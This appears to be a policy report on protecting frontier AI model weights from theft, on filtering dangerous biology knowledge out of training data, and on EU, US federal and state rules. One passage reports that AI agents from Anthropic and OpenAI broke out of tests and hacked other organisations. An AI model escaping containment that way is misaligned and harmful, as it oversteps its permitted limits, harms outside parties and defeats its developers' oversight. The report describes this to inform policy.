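The results for gpt-oss are not very reassuring. Despite the filtering, the larger version almost matched OpenAI's closed frontier model on the test of laboratory troubleshooting in biology. The filter may have missed the skills the test measured, or OpenAI may have restored some of them when it trained the model further for its safety tests. OpenAI may also have filtered the closed model's data in a similar way.

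Anthropic has published more of its research, but *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not applied its latest method, removable modules, to any production model and is not sure it ever will. Any other filtering Anthropic does has evidently left a lot of biology knowledge in its models, since it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

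Some filtering described as a safety measure has little to do with weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the removal of duplicate text, personal data and sexual content. It leaves filtering aimed at individual harms to future training.

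## What governments require of developers

Outsiders know little about how developers filter their training data or guard their weights, partly because few laws require developers to say. The European Union requires companies with the largest models to protect them against theft. The United States has no such national rule, but California makes large developers publish their security practices and follow them, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Other American rules either restrict what companies may send abroad or punish the thief.

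| Rule, as of December 2026 | Whom it covers | What it requires | Penalty | Before or after a theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Companies offering the largest general-purpose models in the EU | Adequate protection; signatories of the Code also report stolen weights within five days | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Both |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | A public security plan that the company follows; a report if a theft leads to death or injury | Up to $1 million per violation | Both, but the company writes the plan |
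| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same developers, if they offer their models in New York | Much the same, with faster reports | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Both, with the same limits |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | Nothing compulsory; it concerns testing before release | None | Before |
| US export controls | Anyone sending listed goods or technology abroad | A licence | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for wilful violations | Mostly after, by limiting the chips a thief can use |
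| US trade-secret and espionage law | Anyone who steals secrets | No stealing | Up to 15 years in prison per count | After, apart from deterrence |

### The EU's security target

The AI Act requires companies to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the largest models and their physical infrastructure (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*), but it does not define "adequate". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and it applies to American companies that offer such models in the EU.

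A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail on what the EU AI Act requires. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, and Meta is the most prominent developer that has not, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and can expect more requests for information.

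Each signatory must set a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers it intends to withstand. According to the Code's text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, these must include insiders and non-state outside groups. The Code describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. RAND describes an SL3 attacker the same way, apart from the currency, so the Code in effect sets SL3 as a minimum.

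The Code is less clear about what companies must do against state attackers. The Security Goal must also cover "other expected threat actors", based on what the model can do now and will probably be able to do later. A company whose model can find new attacks on encryption would struggle to argue that foreign intelligence services are not expected threat actors. But the Code does not define how capable a state attacker a company must be able to withstand, and it does not mention SL4 or SL5 as a target.

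Some of the Code's measures go beyond SL3, such as confidential computing and periodic tests of employees' integrity, both of which RAND recommends at SL4. A signatory may use a different measure if it achieves the same purpose, and may introduce protections in stages as its models improve.

If OpenAI and Anthropic are just below SL3, they may be falling short of a target they agreed to. Anthropic disputes that rating. It has also said that sophisticated insiders are "out of scope" for its current safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with the Code's requirement that companies plan for insiders, including senior researchers and planted employees. The Commission can judge this better than the public can, because signatories must give it a report on each model, generally without redactions, that explains their Security Goal, their protections and how closely these follow guidance such as RAND's.

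The Code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This exemption is sensible because a thief would usually gain nothing by stealing such a model. The Code has no guidance on a model that is worse than the best open-weight model at most things but better at virology.

### The Commission's powers since August

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model, order a company to reduce a risk and impose the fines in the table, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In the most serious cases it can restrict a model's sale or have the company withdraw it, which could stop a company from selling a badly protected model before anyone steals it.

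On its AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves its new powers for cases where discussion is not enough. It may lack the staff to do much more. Christoph cites a recommendation that the Commission have at least 160 people supervising AI models by 2030, and describes the current unit for the riskiest models as small.

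Its first major case concerns a different kind of security failure. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January because their AI agents broke out of tests and hacked other organisations. So far the Commission has only sent requests for information.

The case may settle whether the Act covers models that are not yet on sale. Some lawyers think it does not. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model got out and affected the EU market. This matters for theft because a developer's most capable model is often unreleased. If the official's reasoning also applied to theft, the Act might not protect such a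 model until someone had stolen it. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development, but signing it is voluntary.

### California and New York let companies set the standard

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in effect since January 2026, requires any developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from anyone inside or outside the company who might alter or transfer them. The state can fine a company that does not follow its plan.

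The law does not set a minimum level of security. A company that promised and delivered SL2 would comply, while one that promised SL4 but reached only SL3 could be fined even though its weights were safer. This gives companies a reason to promise little. Publication gives them a reason to promise more, since customers and journalists can compare the plans, but the law lets companies black out details that would endanger their security.

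The fines are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that the full law covers, and 0.002% for a company with $50 billion in revenue. The EU's 3% fine would cost the larger company $1.5 billion.

New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to match California's law more closely. Unlike California's law, the act gives the state's financial regulator broad authority to write detailed rules, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The regulator could therefore explain in more detail how to protect model weights well. New York also dropped an earlier version's requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

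Both laws could still lose force. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the law firm DWT thinks these two could be prime targets.

### A stolen model may not be a reportable incident

California and New York both require developers to report a "critical safety incident". Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their removal, counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights, the developer would not have to tell either state until someone was hurt as a result.

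Even then, the developer would be unlikely to connect an outbreak or an attack with its own model, so it would probably not know it had anything to report. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death, but a theft that has not yet injured anyone does not count as a critical safety incident.

The EU's Code handles theft much better. Signatories must report a breach that exposes their model weights within five days of learning about it, even if no one has been harmed. They must also report a breach if they have good reason to suspect one. California allows 15 days for the incidents it covers, and New York allows 72 hours.

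These deadlines matter less than the definition does. They start when the developer learns of the incident, and in the spying cases Mandiant investigated, the intruders had been inside for a median of 122 days by that point. A European report would reach officials on about day 127 of such an intrusion. If California's law covered the theft, the report it requires would be due on day 137.

Legislators could close the gap by deleting "that results in death or bodily injury". They would then need another limit, or companies would have to report every time an engineer opened a folder of weights by mistake. Requiring a report only when a usable copy may have left the company's control would still cover the important cases.

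California's protection for whistleblowers partly addresses the problem. A developer may not punish employees responsible for managing these risks if they tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public. An employee in such a role who believed that a theft had created such a danger could report it even if the company had no duty to. New York's final law has no equivalent protection, according to MultiState.

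### Voluntary testing in Washington

Under the executive order of 2 June 2026, testing frontier models before release is voluntary, and a company that declines faces no fine. Government tests could help protect model weights indirectly by identifying models that are dangerous without their safeguards and therefore need stronger protection from theft. But officials learn this only about the models that developers submit.

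Three large companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, were already working with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A voluntary system is weak because a company can leave it when the results become inconvenient. Senator Warner argued for compulsory testing nine days after the order.

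### Export controls on weights

An export control requires a licence to send a listed item abroad. On 13 January 2025 the Biden administration extended this requirement to more chips and to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on American policy, points out that the control excluded any model whose developer had published the weights, so it did not cover most open-weight development.

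The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The rule would have required some developers to get permission to keep the weights of their best models in certain foreign data centres. That might have made theft a little harder by reducing the number of places that held the weights.

Export law does little else about theft, because it works on people who intend to follow it. A company that wants to send weights to a foreign subsidiary will apply for a licence, since American courts can reach its customers, bank accounts and executives. A hacker working for a foreign state will not apply for one. The hacker may be breaking export law as well as hacking law, but an extra charge makes little difference if the police cannot arrest them. The courts can reach the developer, but the hacker, not the developer, sent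 the weights abroad.

Export law can still constrain developers heavily. A June 2026 export directive on foreign users led Anthropic to switch off two models.

### Export controls on chips

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks from weights outside the developer's control, but only at the right chokepoints. For a stolen model, the obvious chokepoint is the chips needed to run it.

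Chinese companies had been able to get round restrictions on buying advanced chips by renting them in other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an interim US rule has, since 19 November 2026, required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, even if the chips never enter China.

The rule should do more to limit distillation than to limit a weapons programme that needs only a couple of servers, because training a large student model takes a great deal of computing power. It could also limit a large hacking campaign if the hackers rented chips through a Chinese company. It would not affect a state that already owns enough chips.

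Congress may tighten chip export controls further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes support from both parties for adding stricter limits to the year-end defence bill, which Congress had not passed by early December.

### Proposals against distillation

The US government has so far produced more proposals than rules on distillation. Some administration officials suggested retaliating against distillation with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Others have proposed making companies liable for hosting such models. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions.

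These proposals would do little to keep weapons information from people outside the United States. If an American platform removed a Chinese model, a group elsewhere could still download it from a Chinese platform. The restrictions might discourage companies from distillation by making it less profitable, but they would also hurt American hospitals and security firms that use the models.

Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but says developers of both open and closed models should reduce foreseeable risks. This addresses the concern about weapons more directly, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous whether it gained that ability through distillation or legitimate research. However, a Chinese developer would have little reason to obey an American requirement unless it wanted American customers.

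### What the law on theft adds

American law punishes people who steal AI models mainly through the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Stealing a trade secret for commercial gain carries up to 10 years in prison per count, and stealing one to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15. The weights of a closed model probably qualify as a trade secret because their value depends on other people not having them.

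To qualify, the owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. This gives developers a small legal incentive to protect their weights, because a careless company could lose its case. The incentive probably stops well below SL4, since a court is unlikely to find a company unreasonable for failing to stop a foreign intelligence service.

The prosecution of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding shows that the law works slowly even when the thief lives in California. According to the indictment, Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. He avoided detection in part by copying the text into a note-taking program on his work laptop and converting the notes to PDFs. Google found those uploads only at the end of 2023, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese AI company.

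A jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, three years and eight months after the first upload. If he had taken a model's weights, the model would have been obsolete before the trial began.

His conviction may still deter other employees, which is useful because insiders are one of the main ways a foreign state can get past strong technical security.

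### Whether to make strong security compulsory

Neuberger, the former US security official, wants the government to require better protection, while Anthropic emphasises cooperation with the government. Rosen, who studied the companies' security, says they would benefit from the government's expertise and classified threat assessments, according to The Free Press Journal (2026).

These positions are compatible, because the government could share its intelligence and also require companies to act on it. A company cannot easily design defences against methods that only intelligence agencies know about, so a demanding standard might be impossible to meet without government help. But help alone does not remove the commercial pressure to spend money and staff on improving models instead of securing them.

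Developers have a mixed record of improving security voluntarily. In May 2024 RAND listed seven measures that developers should take first, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and using confidential computing. It judged that developers could adopt all seven within a year, though none was widespread at the time. More than two years later, outside reviewers put the two leading companies at or just below SL3.

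An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had recently delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightly restricted the use of its development computers, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli news report. This shows that a company can slow down for security without a law requiring it, but it also supports the companies' warning that better security is expensive.

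People who worry about slower research are often concerned about competition with China. A rough calculation suggests that the delay could be worthwhile even if staying ahead were the only aim. Suppose a developer has a lead of 6 to 12 months, and a theft would wipe it out. A six-week delay uses up between 12% and 23% of that lead, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft by more than 12 to 23 percentage points. It would also help keep the model away from weapons programmes. The calculation assumes that the security work stops a capable state, which some of RAND's experts doubted.

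Lawfare has also published an argument that the United States can regulate AI at home even if China does not. Security rules are a good example, since an American developer's main protection against a foreign competitor is that the competitor does not have its model.

A harder objection is that strict rules could concentrate control over AI. A law requiring SL4 or SL5 would keep out smaller competitors, because only a few companies could afford the buildings, staff and hardware. A government that provided the guards and intelligence would also gain influence over who could use the models. Governments can shut out fewer companies by applying the rules only to the most dangerous models, much as the EU's Code exempts models weaker than one that is already free to download. Government influence is harder to avoid, because protection at SL5 probably requires help from national security agencies.

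RAND wrote its security levels as guidelines and advised against treating them as requirements or as part of a compliance regime. A legislature that copied RAND's 2024 list into law could force companies to keep buying protections that attackers had learned to defeat. Requiring a result, such as withstanding a defined class of attacker, would be safer because the methods could be updated. The EU's Code does this up to about SL3.

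### Independent audits

How well a security requirement works depends on how well compliance can be checked. Anthropic complained that RAND had assessed its security without access to its internal systems, and an audit with that access could show whether RAND's assessment was accurate. According to ProtoThema, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, supports giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems to assess models and safeguards.

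*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that cover a whole AI company, including its protection against model theft. Auditors would examine confidential records, interview staff and compare their findings with the company's promises, the law and good practice. The full report would go to executives, the board and in some cases regulators, while the public would get a summary without the sensitive details.

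The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, where auditors would have deeper access and rely less on the company's word. At the highest level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels.

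A company that chooses and pays its auditor may look for a lenient one, so Brundage and colleagues suggest a body to supervise auditors and waiting periods before people move between auditing and the industry. A good audit result can become outdated within days if the company changes its systems, so they also want continuous monitoring as well as periodic reviews. An auditor's notes on a company's weaknesses would be very useful to a thief, but keeping the most sensitive material on the company's premises would reduce that risk.

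### Bills in Congress

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill in the House of Representatives that would require large frontier developers to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. According to Broadband Breakfast, a company that did not comply could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. At that rate, a violation that lasted 122 days, the length of the median spy's intrusion, could cost up to $122 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation in California.

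The auditors would check whether the company followed its own safety plan, so a company could pass by promising little, as it could under California's law. The draft would also stop states from regulating AI development for three years, which would probably suspend much of what California and New York require. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

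Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Officials could use the power to block models to enforce security if they considered a model unsafe when its weights were poorly protected.

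Neither proposal had become law by early December, and bills that the current Congress does not pass will lapse in early January. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Lau and colleagues write that it is still unclear what the new majority will do about AI and that states may move faster than Congress.
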